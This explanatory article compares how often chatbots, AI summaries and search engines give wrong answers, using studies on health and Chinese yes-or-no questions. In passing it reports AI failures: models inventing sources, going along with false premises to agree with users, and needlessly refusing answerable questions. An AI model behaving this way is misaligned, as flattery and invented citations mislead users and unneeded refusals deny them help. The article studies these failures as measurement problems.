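# Wrong answers from chatbots and from search engines: how their error rates are measured and compared

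## What counts as a wrong answer from a chatbot and from a search engine

A search engine finds web pages that match the words a person types. *Traditional search* returns a ranked list of links, each with a short extract from the page, and no AI-written answer. A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write answers to questions. A *chatbot* is a language model, with or without web access, that people question in conversation. During the 2020s many people began asking chatbots the factual questions they used to put to search engines, and researchers and news organisations have published figures for how often each is wrong.

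Error rates for chatbots and search engines are hard to compare because the two produce different kinds of output. A chatbot gives one answer, which anyone who knows the right answer can mark. A search engine gives a page of links, and the reader has to draw an answer from pages that may be true, false or years out of date. To compare how often the two are wrong, one first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer when the output is a list of links.

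### One question, four systems

The correct answer to "How many moons does Saturn have?" is a single number, but it keeps changing. *Six Moons of Saturn* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 2026), an entry in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day, gives 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026. *Saturn's moons and rings*, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) page last updated on 27 October 2026, gives the same figure. A study could therefore use 293 as the *ground truth*, the answer it treats as correct when marking the systems.

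Many web pages give older totals for Saturn's moons. In March 2025 the International Astronomical Union recognised 128 new moons at once, which brought the count to 274, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Astronomers Discover 128 New Moons Orbiting Saturn*, so the earlier count must have been 146. Eleven more on 16 March 2026 brought the total to 285, according to EarthSky's *More moons for Jupiter and Saturn! New totals here* (2026). The total also depends on whether it includes only confirmed moons. One object in the rings, which NASA's *Saturn Moons Facts* mentions under the nickname Peggy, may be a moon forming or breaking up, or no moon at all.

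A traditional search engine does most of its work before the user types a question. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find, though some sites block them and some pages require a login. In the second stage, indexing, Google analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent the group, and may store the information it has gathered in its index. In the last stage, Google matches the user's query against the index and orders the pages by its estimate of their quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the user's location, language and device.

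The right page can drop out at any of these stages. The crawler may not have come back since the page changed, the page may never have entered the index, or it may rank fortieth. Ranking can also favor a page that matches the query perfectly but has the wrong number on it. *How many moons does Saturn have?*, a page on Cool Cosmos, an astronomy education site at Caltech, has the user's question word for word as its title but gives the wrong answer, 62. The reader then skims the extracts, opens a page or two and settles on a number, which no engine controls.

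A chatbot answering from training alone produces a reply word by word, each word a likely continuation of the text so far, instead of ranking pages. What it retains about Saturn's moons comes from text that its developers collected before a cutoff date. If that date fell in February 2026, the best answer it could give is 274. It could easily give a worse one, because 62 and 146 have been on the web longer and may appear in more of the training text. An invented total reads as fluently as a correct one, and because the number isn't drawn from a particular document, the user has no link to follow.

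Web access should often fix this, but it adds steps. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, divides the process into deciding whether to search, writing queries, and writing a response. The decision to search depends partly on the model and partly on operator instructions that the user can't see. If the chatbot doesn't search, it answers from training alone, often without the user noticing. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, in a setup where searching was optional. It didn't search, and replied that he was still alive.

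If the model does search, it first shortens the user's message to a few words. It may send several queries at once, or send them one after another and use terms from earlier results in later queries. A careless query can leave out a detail that the answer depends on. In an example from *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a model had to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter.

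A model can write a good query and still rely on a poor source. In another of Kale's cases, the query about who was president of Mozambique in 1996 was fine, but the model relied on a newspaper article from 1975 and answered Samora Machel instead of Joaquim Chissano. A model can also find the right page and misreport it. Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, one model retrieved a list of host cities that included Paris 2024 but answered Tokyo. A model could make the same mistakes on the Saturn question. A query without a date could lead it to NASA's moon page, whose headline figure is still 146, and a hasty reading of the EarthSky article could lead it to answer "11".

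A chatbot's reply mixes material from different sources. Amani and colleagues broke chatbot replies into single claims and looked for each one in the pages the chatbot had retrieved. Some claims came from pages that the reply did not cite. Others had no support in any of the retrieved pages, so they had probably come from training. The chatbot had also made up a few of the links.

The fourth system is the *AI summary*, an AI-written answer above the search results. Google calls its version AI Overviews. According to Google's guide to these features, a model first turns the user's question into a set of related queries. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google's ranking systems then retrieve pages from the ordinary search index, and the summary draws on those pages and links to them. An AI summary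 can therefore fail in the same ways as traditional search, and the model can also introduce errors when it writes the summary. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for the capital of Georgia, the country, the AI Overview's answer was Atlanta, the capital of the US state. When they asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the answer was no at first and yes five minutes later.

Google's *AI features and your website* explains that AI Overviews are designed to appear only on queries where they add something; on other queries, the user gets traditional search. When a summary does appear, it can disagree with the pages linked below it. For example, the summary might give 285 while a linked page gives 293. A tester has to choose whether to grade the summary, the links, or the number the user ends up accepting.

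### Kinds of failure

The table groups these failures, and a few that the discussion of the four systems did not cover, by what the user sees. The chatbot rows also apply to AI summaries. Most of the examples are hypothetical.

| System | Failure | What it could look like for Saturn's moons |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Invented fact or source | A total that no astronomer ever published, or a link to a NASA page that does not exist |
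| Chatbot | Outdated answer | 274, which was right until March 2026 |
| Chatbot | Misread source | 11, from an article about eleven new moons |
| Chatbot | Misread question | A count of the named moons only |
| Chatbot | Acceptance of a false premise | To "Why does Jupiter have more moons than Saturn?", an explanation based on Jupiter's greater mass |
| Chatbot | Needless refusal | "I can't give a reliable figure" |
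| Search | No relevant page | Links about Saturn, the former car brand |
| Search | Relevant page that does not settle the question | A page on how astronomers find small moons |
| Search | False page ranked high | A hobby site with Jupiter's total under Saturn's name |
| Search | Outdated page | 62 or 146 |
| Search | Pages that disagree | 146 on one page, 293 on the next |

The false-premise row needs a different question, because "How many moons does Saturn have?" assumes nothing false. One example is "Why does Jupiter have more moons than Saturn?" Jupiter has 115 confirmed moons by Nemiroff and Bonnell's count, far fewer than Saturn, so the right reply corrects the user before explaining anything. A study with only neutral questions cannot detect a failure to correct a false premise.

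Declining to answer is a fault when the answer could have been found, but it is the best reply to a question that can't yet be answered, such as how many moons Saturn will have in 2040. In both cases the user gets a *non-answer*, as happens with a search engine when no page on the list settles the question. A non-answer is unhelpful but doesn't misinform the user. Whether it lowers a system's score depends on the accuracy formula.

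Some studies use *hallucination* for a statement that is false or invented, and others use it for a statement that the model's sources do not support, whether or not it is true. Suppose a chatbot says Saturn has 146 moons and links to NASA's moon page, which gives that number. The answer is a *supported claim*, meaning that the cited source bears it out, but it is false. If the chatbot instead answers 293 and links to the European Space Agency's *Saturn's moons*, the number is right, but the source does not establish it because the page gives only "over 250". A study that checks facts would count only the answer of 146 as wrong, while a study that checks citations would count only the answer of 293 as wrong.

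Marking rules also determine whether an approximate answer counts as wrong. "Nearly 300" is a sensible answer to give a child but a poor one in a quiz. Kale counted a reply as correct only if it matched the reference answer or a listed variant of it, which works well for names and dates. Under such a rule "nearly 300" is an error, though a more lenient marker would accept it.

Disagreement between sources is the one search failure that a chatbot tends to hide. Kirsten and colleagues observe that a results list spreads ambiguity and disagreement over several entries, whereas an AI-written answer resolves them into one. A reader who sees 62, 146 and 293 in neighbouring extracts has some warning that the sources disagree, which is lost if a chatbot retrieves all three pages but confidently answers "146". The list is not obviously better for people, though, because someone in a hurry may take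 the top number and never notice the others.

### Relevance, truth and precision at k

Search engines had a long tradition of evaluation before chatbots arrived, so one might expect a standard error rate to borrow. There isn't one. Evaluators have mostly asked whether the results are relevant, that is, whether each page deals with what the user wanted to know, along with matters such as freshness and variety. Among the relevance measures that Kirsten and colleagues list, the simplest is precision. Since few people read past the first screen, evaluators usually compute it for the top of the list only and call it *precision at k*:

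precision at k = (number of relevant pages among the first k results) ÷ k

Here is a small example. The order is made up, and so is the car dealer. The other four pages are real.

| Rank | Page | Total on the page | Relevant? | Correct in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cool Cosmos | 62 | Yes | No |
| 2 | NASA | 146 | Yes | No |
| 3 | A dealer in used Saturn cars | None | No | – |
| 4 | ESA | "over 250" | Yes | True, but not a total |
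| 5 | DLR | 293 | Yes | Yes |

Precision at 1 is 1 ÷ 1, a perfect score, even though the top page's total is 231 moons too low. Precision at 3 is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, and precision at 5 is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Only one of the five pages has the right total. If Cool Cosmos corrected its total from 62 to 293, these scores would not change, because the page already counts as relevant. Precision at k is useful for evaluating a search engine, but it measures relevance rather than accuracy, so subtracting it from 1 does not give an error rate.

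Counting false pages instead does not help much. Two of the five pages have an outdated total, which makes 40 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how many readers end up with a wrong answer. Given the same list, a reader who trusts the top result gets 62, which is wrong, and one who skips down to the space agency she has heard of gets 146, which is also wrong. A reader who looks for the most recent date on a page gets the right answer, 293. Another sees that the pages disagree and gives up without an answer.

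So a results page has an error rate only once researchers decide how a reader gets an answer from it. They can write a *user model*, a rule that simulates how a person turns a list of results into one answer, or they can show the page to real people and record what they conclude. Either way, the error rate describes the search engine and the reader together. How far down the reader looks can matter as much as the quality of the pages. Earlier research cited by Kirsten and colleagues suggests that people rarely look beyond the first ten results and often not beyond the first three, and in the example a reader who stops at three doesn't see 293.

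### Product, version and date

Wrong answers are harder to classify now that chatbots search the web and search pages carry AI answers. Google also has AI Mode, a conversational form of search. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that under changes Google announced in May 2026, users can ask a follow-up question inside an AI Overview and continue the conversation in AI Mode. A complaint that "Google was wrong" could therefore refer to the links, the AI Overview or AI Mode.

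The model behind a product also changes, sometimes overnight. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Google switched AI Mode to a new default model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for all users and also gave it the hardest questions that AI Overviews handle. Google's announcement, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026), describes a worldwide release. Southern notes that the switch came two days into a core update, Google's term for a broad revision of its ranking systems. Tests from early and late November would therefore differ in both the model and the ranking, and nobody outside Google could easily tell which had changed the score.

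Testers cannot rely on the AI Mode screen to identify the model they are testing. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google removed the model's name from the header within days of the switch. Google had also opened a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to Pro subscribers, when previously only Ultra subscribers could use it. Two people who type the same question into AI Mode at the same time may therefore get answers from different models.

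The way researchers access a model also matters. They often use its API, the interface that companies provide for other software, where the hidden instructions can differ from those in the public app. Amani and colleagues saw Grok and DeepSeek send several queries at once in their apps but only one at a time through the API, and they think different instructions are the likely cause. A model's name may also not fully identify what was tested. Kirsten and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4o in one setup that always searched the web and in another that let the model choose whether to search.

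The answer key also needs a date. A tester who collected answers in the last week of March 2026 would have to mark 285 moons as correct, but by July the same answer was wrong.

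## Health questions put to search engines and language models

Yes-or-no questions make answers easier to mark, because web pages and chatbot replies can get the same labels: yes, no, or no answer. In *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025) put 150 such questions to four search engines and seven language models. The search engines were right 50–70 percent of the time and the models about 80 percent. Much of that gap comes from web pages that gave no answer.

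### How a results page became a yes or a no

The questions come from the Health Misinformation Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared data. The team, based at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, took 50 questions from each of the track's three years, 2020 to 2022. The 2020 questions are all about COVID-19, while the later ones cover a wide range of treatments, such as "Is dexamethasone a good treatment for croup?" The track's organisers set the reference answer to each question, in this case "yes", from their reading of current medical practice.

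For the *search arm* of the study, the team put the same questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and saved the top 20 unpaid results. Software cut each page into passages, and MonoT5, a model trained to rank passages, selected those that best matched the question. The team then gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the question with a passage and told it to reply "yes", "no" or "no answer provided" from the passage alone. They compared these replies with the ground truth.

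The paper calls the resulting score precision, but this measure is stricter than the precision at k in the Saturn example because a page must give the right answer to count. Pages that are on topic but give a wrong answer or no clear answer do not count.

The models received the same questions through an API, with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", so they couldn't decline. A model that guessed would be right about half the time, but a search engine got no credit for a page without an answer.

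### Pages that give no answer

At any given rank, the page returned gave no clear yes or no for an average of 15 to 20 of the 50 questions in a set. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues stopped counting these pages as failures, the search engines' precision rose to 80–90 percent, as high as the models' or higher. They put the share of results with wrong answers at 10–15 percent.

Suppose that 55 of 100 results answer the question correctly, 10 answer it incorrectly and 35 don't settle it. These numbers are invented but roughly fit the published ranges.

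- Counting every page: 55 ÷ 100 = 55 percent
- Counting only pages with a definite answer: 55 ÷ 65 = 85 percent

The same choice arises for any system that answers questions. *End-to-end accuracy* is correct answers divided by all questions, so non-answers count against the system. *Conditional accuracy* is correct answers divided by the questions on which the system gave a definite answer. The two are identical for the models in this study because the instructions ruled out non-answers, which in effect forced a model to guess when it had no basis for an answer. If a reader likewise tossed a coin for each of the 35 unhelpful pages, the 55 right answers would rise to 72 or 73 on average, and most of the gap to the models would close.

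The research centre's own summary contrasts search engines and language models less sharply than the headline does. CiTIUS's *From 'Dr. Google' to ChatGPT* reports 60–70 percent correct answers for search engines and 80–90 percent for the models, but it also quotes the team's estimate that, at best, both are wrong 10–15 percent of the time.

Some of the wrong answers attributed to search engines may be GPT-3's misreadings. The paper cites an earlier result in which GPT-3 scored 85 percent on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test. Reading a passage for a yes or no is probably easier, but if GPT-3 misread even one passage in twenty, it could noticeably affect an error rate of 10–15 percent. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 can extract answers incorrectly and plan to have people check them.

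Bing looked slightly stronger, but the team found no significant difference between any two search engines at rank 1 or over the top 20 pages. Precision did not drop noticeably further down the list.

### The lazy user and the diligent user

To estimate how often people would reach a correct answer from the pages, the team modeled two kinds of user. The *lazy user* reads the results from the top and accepts the first definite answer. The *diligent user* keeps reading until three pages have given definite answers, then follows the majority. Both skip pages that don't answer the question.

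Here is an invented results list for the croup question, where the right answer is "yes":

| Rank | Answer on the page | Lazy user | Diligent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Reads on | Reads on |
| 2 | No | Stops and decides "no" | One vote for "no" |
| 3 | Yes | – | One vote each |
| 4 | None | – | Reads on |
| 5 | Yes | – | Stops and decides "yes", two votes to one |

The correct answer in this example is "yes". The lazy user stops at rank 2, which reads "no", and is wrong. The diligent user continues to rank 5 and is right, because ranks 3 and 5 both read "yes". If all three answers were reversed, the lazy user would be right and the diligent user wrong. If the list ends before the diligent user finds three definite answers, the team's pseudocode lets her accept a single answer or two that agree. She reaches no decision if she has found one "yes" and one "no".

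In the study, diligence did not reduce the share of wrong decisions. The lazy user did as well or better, and the diligent user more often reached no decision. The diligent user also inspected about three times as many results, averaging 4.3 to 5.5 depending on the engine and the set, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 for the lazy user.

The most likely reason that reading more pages doesn't help is that several pages often make the same error. Where one site recommends a useless remedy, the next two often recommend it as well. If errors were independent and each definite answer had an 85 percent chance of being right, taking the majority of three answers would reduce wrong decisions from 15 percent to 6 percent.

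Neither simulated user considers who published a page. Real readers might trust a hospital's page more than a supplement shop's, but testing this would require trials with members of the public.

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues say that the models generally still beat the two simulated users, who skip pages that don't answer the question. This is their reply to the objection that search seems at least as good as a model that is right 80 percent of the time, since search precision reaches 80–90 percent when those pages are excluded.

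Both findings can be true, because precision is calculated over pages and the simulated users' accuracy is calculated over questions. For example, two questions might each return 20 results. For the first, 16 pages give a definite answer and all are right, while for the second, only four do and all are wrong. Precision is then 80 percent, because 16 of the 20 definite answers are right. But each simulated user gets only one of the two questions right, so their accuracy is 50 percent. The real lists were surely less lopsided, but this kind of clustering would still make users' accuracy lower than the precision of the pages. Every question that ends without a decision lowers the users' score further.

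The answer also depends on the model. On the 2022 questions, accuracy without worked examples ranged from 48 to 90 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. Someone using the worst combination would probably have done better with a search engine, since 60 percent of the top ten results for those questions gave the right answer, even with non-answers counted as failures.

### The wording of the prompt

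The team asked each question in three ways. One prompt contained the question alone. Another began "I am a non-expert user searching for medical advice online". The "expert" prompt introduced a committee of scientists and doctors reviewing the best research and choosing between "yes" and "no". These are some of the results for the 2022 questions, in percent correct:

| Model | Question only | "Non-expert" | "Expert" |
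|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3) | 76 | 48 | 68 |
| Flan-T5 | 56 | 54 | 74 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 76 | 80 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 86 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 80 | 80 |

When the prompt described the user as a layperson, the older GPT-3 model's accuracy fell by 28 points. The expert prompt generally worked best, but GPT-4's accuracy still fell to 68 percent with it on the 2021 set. On the same set and with the same prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 36 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding one to three worked examples to the prompt helped the weaker models but made little difference to the stronger ones.

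Each set has 50 questions, so GPT-4's score of 68 percent means 34 right answers, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Small gaps between models on a single set could therefore be due to chance, but the drop for text-davinci-002 is too large for chance to explain.

The models may also have been trained on some of the questions. TREC published the 2020 and 2021 sets in the middle of those years, early enough for several models' training data to include them. The paper treats the 2022 set as free of this problem because it appeared after all the models had been created. That can't be right for Llama 3, whose training data runs to the end of 2023, according to the paper itself.

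Later work found that a user's assumptions affect accuracy even with stronger models. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, rewrote 27 of the 2021 questions to presuppose the wrong answer. For a treatment that doesn't work, the user would say her doctor had recommended it and ask how it works. With these false premises, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 88.9 percent on the neutral wording to 66.7 percent, and GPT-5's fell from 81.6 to 66.7 percent.

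### Wrong answers and doubtful answer keys

To find out why models failed, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues took the questions that every model had got wrong and asked them again with no limit on answer length. By the published percentages, all seven models failed on four of the 150 questions when given the question alone, and on seven questions when given the expert prompt. The resulting list of error types is a useful description, but it is based on very few questions.

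The models' most common error was contradicting medical consensus, which the team also considers the most harmful. GPT-4, for example, replied that evening primrose oil may reduce eczema symptoms, a claim the clinical evidence doesn't support. Other replies were too ambiguous to mark as correct. Asked whether ankle braces help to heal a fracture, one model answered "no" but added that they give support and ease pain during healing, which a patient might find more useful than a bare "yes". With the expert prompt, the models contradicted the consensus less often but gave ambiguous replies more often.

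The remaining errors came from misread questions, though the answer key is disputable here. When asked "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?", the models replied along the lines of "No, bleach should not be ingested". The key has "yes", because bleach disinfects surfaces, so the study counted these replies as errors. The team finds it hardly conceivable that a person would read the question as the models did. But the question doesn't mention surfaces, and most of the TREC questions ask whether a treatment works on a patient. Someone who asks it in that setting may well be thinking of swallowing bleach, and for that person "no" is both true and the safer reply.

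Another TREC question has a similar weakness. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), a test built on 81 of the track's questions, gives "yes" as the answer to "Can coffee help you lose weight?" The evidence is a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) which found that caffeine *might* promote weight loss. A careful doctor could agree with both that finding and the page labelled incorrect, which asks whether coffee can magically make people lose weight and answers "Of Course Not!"

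Search engines did badly on the same questions that defeated the models. The table gives the average share of right answers in the top ten results across the four engines:

| Question set | All questions | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53% | 6% |
| 2021 | 50% | 23% |
| 2022 | 60% | 4% |

On the questions that all the models failed, the first page of search results seldom had the right answer either, which is discouraging for someone who wants to check a chatbot's answer. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more with the questions than with the models. That seems right, though the problem could be of several kinds. A doubtful answer key, for example, would lower the scores of both search engines and models. The measure used for search results also groups wrong pages with pages that give no answer, so when 6 percent are right, the other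 94 percent aren't necessarily all wrong.

### Feeding search results to a model

Chatbots that search the web combine a search engine with a language model, and the team tested a simple version of this. They gave five of the models a passage from one of Google's top five results, with a prompt to weigh it against what the model had learned in training. Four of the five models became less accurate on the COVID-19 questions. The passages mostly helped on the other two sets. With the expert prompt, text-davinci-002's accuracy on the 2021 questions rose from 36 percent to over 70 percent. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and the team calls the results inconclusive.

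The quality of the passages had a clearer effect. The models rarely failed when all three passages they received were correct, but their accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 sets. However, questions for which Google returns three wrong passages are probably hard, and a model might have missed them anyway. Separating the effect of the passages from the difficulty of the question requires giving a model different passages for the same question.

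Zhang and colleagues and Amirshahi and colleagues both did this, using pages whose answers were known to be right or wrong. The figures below are the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions. Those from Amirshahi and colleagues are for pages written by people.

| Model | Questions | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HealthContradict | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 |
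| GPT-4.1 mini | HealthContradict | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | TREC 2021 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | TREC 2021 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | TREC 2020 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | TREC 2020 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 |

Every model scores close to perfect when given one good page, but one bad page can make it wrong more often than right. The COVID-19 questions of 2020 are the exception. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models harder against misinformation about COVID-19 than about subjects such as treating warts with duct tape.

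The HealthContradict rows need some care because the models were told to answer from the supplied page, so a model that repeated a false page was partly following instructions. The right answer is also "no" in 73.5 percent of the test's 920 cases, so a program that always replied "no" would score within four points of what GPT-4o scored without a page. When Zhang and colleagues supplied a correct and an incorrect page together, GPT-4o scored 94.5 percent with the correct page first and 81.1 percent with it second, but one small biomedical model did better with the correct page second.

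Whether a web search helps therefore depends on how often it finds a correct page. By the table's figures for the 2021 questions, GPT-4.1 gains from reading a single page only if such pages are correct at least 85 percent of the time, because a wrong page lowers its accuracy much more than a correct one raises it. For GPT-5, the threshold is about 69 percent. The Santiago team found that 80–90 percent of pages with a definite answer were correct, which is around GPT-4.1's threshold and above GPT-5's. These thresholds are rough, because they treat page quality as independent of the question and real chatbots read several pages at once.

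Earlier results were worse. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (Zuccon, 2023) found that evidence in the prompt could override what ChatGPT had learned in training and that this made its answers less correct. CSIRO (2024), Australia's national science agency, reported on related work in which Zuccon and Bevan Koopman asked ChatGPT 100 health questions, such as whether drinking vinegar will dissolve a stuck fish bone. ChatGPT scored 80 percent on the question alone and 63 percent when the prompt included evidence for or against the treatment. Koopman said the score dropped whether or not the evidence was correct. The newer models in the table clearly do not show this drop.

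CSIRO also reported 28 percent accuracy for prompts that included evidence and allowed "unsure" as an answer. The other 72 percent includes both "unsure" replies and false answers, and the announcement doesn't separate them, so it can't be read as the error rate.

### Tests of newer models

The Santiago team tested models from 2022 to 2024. The oldest were two versions of GPT-3, and the newest was a medical version of Llama 3 released in August 2024. Both Llama models were small, with 8 billion parameters each. The study's 80 percent is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a chatbot in late 2026, especially one that searches the web before answering.

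Later comparisons with search engines mostly use expert ratings instead of error counts. Ren and Sun (2026), in *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, put 45 questions to five models and three search engines in December 2024. Experts gave the models a median quality score of 4.00 and the search engines 3.50. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, two physicians gave GPT-4o's answers an average accuracy rating of 5.83 and Google's 4.75. Both results favour the models, but the ratings don't measure how many answers were false, because an answer can lose a point for being incomplete as well as for being dangerous.

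*Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google*, a comparison on gynecologic cancer, counts only the top unsponsored page as Google's answer. This is harsher on Google than the lazy user model, in which the user moves on to the next result if the first page doesn't answer the question.

Amirshahi and colleagues tested GPT-5, the newest model in any of these health tests, but did not test search engines. The closest successor to the Santiago design is *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), which applies that design's lazy and diligent users to yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs.

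## Yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs

The Santiago team told its models to answer "yes" or "no", so the study could not measure how often a model would decline if allowed to. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, by Geng Liu and three colleagues in Italy and China, tested three search engines, three language models and three AI summaries on 12,165 questions from Chinese search logs, and let the models reply "uncertain". All nine systems were right about three-quarters of the time when they gave a definite answer. The share of questions that got a definite answer varied far more, from 43 percent for one model to over 95 percent for one search engine.

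### Building the answer key

The questions come from T2Ranking, a 2023 dataset for testing how well search systems rank passages. It pairs 307,706 Chinese queries with passages from web pages. Human judges graded each passage from 0, for one that has nothing to do with the query, to 3, for one that contains the answer. Liu and colleagues narrowed the queries down in three steps:

- 135,860 queries had a passage with the top grade.
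- 22,052 of those were yes-or-no questions.
- 12,165 of those asked about a checkable fact and had a passage that settled it.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, did the sorting in the last two steps. Its instructions included examples such as "Is 39.5 a fever?" and "Is BB cream a foundation?" It then answered each question "yes", "no" or "uncertain" using only the accompanying passage. The team dropped the uncertain cases and used the other answers as the ground truth. More than half of the remaining questions, 6,610, are about health.

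The key therefore records the answer in a web passage, which may be wrong. T2Ranking's judges graded whether a passage answers the query, so a passage that answers it wrongly could still get the top grade. The passages are also at least two years older than the search results, which the team collected between January and March 2026. If the right answer changed in the meantime, an up-to-date reply counts as an error. This probably affects few questions like the one about fever, but more of those about finance or technology, the next largest topics.

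The selection may also favour search engines. The team kept only questions that at least one web passage settles, so the test has few cases where a person searches for something the web can't answer.

Three people checked 100 cases from each stage of the sorting, but the published results give little information about the accuracy of the key. The annotators reached a majority on every case when judging whether something was a yes-or-no question and whether it was checkable, which was almost certain with three people choosing between two options. For the answers themselves, at least two annotators agreed in 97 percent of cases. How often the majority agreed with DeepSeek-R1 matters more, but the paper reports this only for the topic labels, where the match was 95 percent.

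### Nine systems and one set of labels

The search engines were Baidu, Bing's Chinese version and Sogou, and the three AI summaries came from the same companies. The models were Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-R1. The team queried them through their APIs and told them to answer in one word without searching the web. The instructions were to answer "uncertain" if confidence was low, the question was ambiguous or reliable information was lacking.

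Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 Turbo each labelled the search results and summaries "yes", "no" or "uncertain", because these texts don't come as one-word answers. The team used the majority label, or "uncertain" if all three models disagreed. For the search engines, the team labelled up to ten results per question and applied the Santiago study's two types of user, lazy and diligent. The figures below are for the lazy user, who accepts the first definite answer.

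### Three formulas

Liu and colleagues scored every system on conditional accuracy (correct answers ÷ definite answers) and end-to-end accuracy (correct answers ÷ all questions), and added a third measure:

uncertainty rate = questions without a definite answer ÷ all questions

End-to-end accuracy therefore equals conditional accuracy multiplied by the share of questions that got a definite answer. Qwen-Max gave a definite answer to about 5,194 of the 12,165 questions, or 42.7 percent, so its uncertainty rate was 57.3 percent. About 4,098 of the definite answers, or 78.9 percent, were right. Dividing 4,098 by 12,165 gives an end-to-end accuracy of 33.7 percent.

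The table shows the results for all nine systems, in percent. The last column is calculated from the others, as the share of questions with a definite answer minus the share with a correct one.

| System | Conditional accuracy | End-to-end accuracy | Uncertainty rate | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu search | 75.2 | 71.8 | 4.5 | 23.7 |
| Bing China search | 74.5 | 68.7 | 7.8 | 23.5 |
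| Sogou search | 74.1 | 61.6 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Bing AI summary | 74.3 | 61.3 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| Baidu AI summary | 73.8 | 58.4 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| Sogou AI summary | 74.2 | 56.3 | 24.1 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 55.3 | 24.4 | 20.3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 73.6 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen-Max | 78.9 | 33.7 | 57.3 | 9.0 |

Qwen-Max has the highest conditional accuracy of the nine systems and the lowest end-to-end accuracy. The other eight are within two percentage points of each other on conditional accuracy, but their end-to-end accuracy differs by type of system. It is 61.6–71.8 percent for the search engines, 56.3–61.3 percent for the summaries and 33.7–55.3 percent for the models.

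Ranking the nine systems by fewest wrong answers nearly reverses their order by most correct answers. Baidu's search engine gave the most correct answers but also the most wrong ones, on nearly 24 percent of all questions. Qwen-Max gave a wrong answer to 9 percent. A headline could truthfully call Qwen-Max either the most or the least reliable of the nine, depending on whether reliability means giving few wrong answers or many correct ones.

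In these formulas, "all questions" means those for which the team obtained a usable output. Leaving out the rest hardly affects the scores for Baidu's and Bing's summaries, which were missing for 40 and 6 questions respectively, but Sogou's summary was missing for 3,711. Counting those as non-answers would reduce Sogou's end-to-end accuracy from 56.3 to about 39 percent. That would be harsh, though, because a Sogou user who sees no summary still has the list of links.

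### When the right answer is "no"

Every system did better on questions whose answer was "yes". These are the shares of definite answers that were correct:

| Type of system | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, lazy user | Over 88% | 32–45% |
| AI summaries | Over 82% | Under 60% |
| Language models | Over 77% | Under 65% |

So when the answer was "no", the first definite search result was wrong more often than right. Reading further raised the diligent user's accuracy above 91 percent on "yes" questions but hardly changed it on "no" questions, which fits the earlier finding that several pages often repeat the same error.

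Liu and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. The first is that web pages contain more affirmative claims than denials. Someone who searches for whether a food cures a disease will mostly find pages that mention the two together, and many of those recommend the food. The second is that language models tend to give answers that agree with what a question seems to assume. The GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 results with false premises in the health tests are consistent with this.

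Errors in the answer key could account for part of the gap. "Yes" questions outnumber "no" questions by more than two to one, so random labelling errors affect a larger share of the "no" group. If DeepSeek-R1 mislabelled 5 percent of questions at random, about 11 percent of the questions labelled "no" would really be "yes" questions, while only 2 percent of those labelled "yes" would really be "no" questions. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore lose far more points on the "no" side, but that error rate couldn't produce a gap of more than 40 points.

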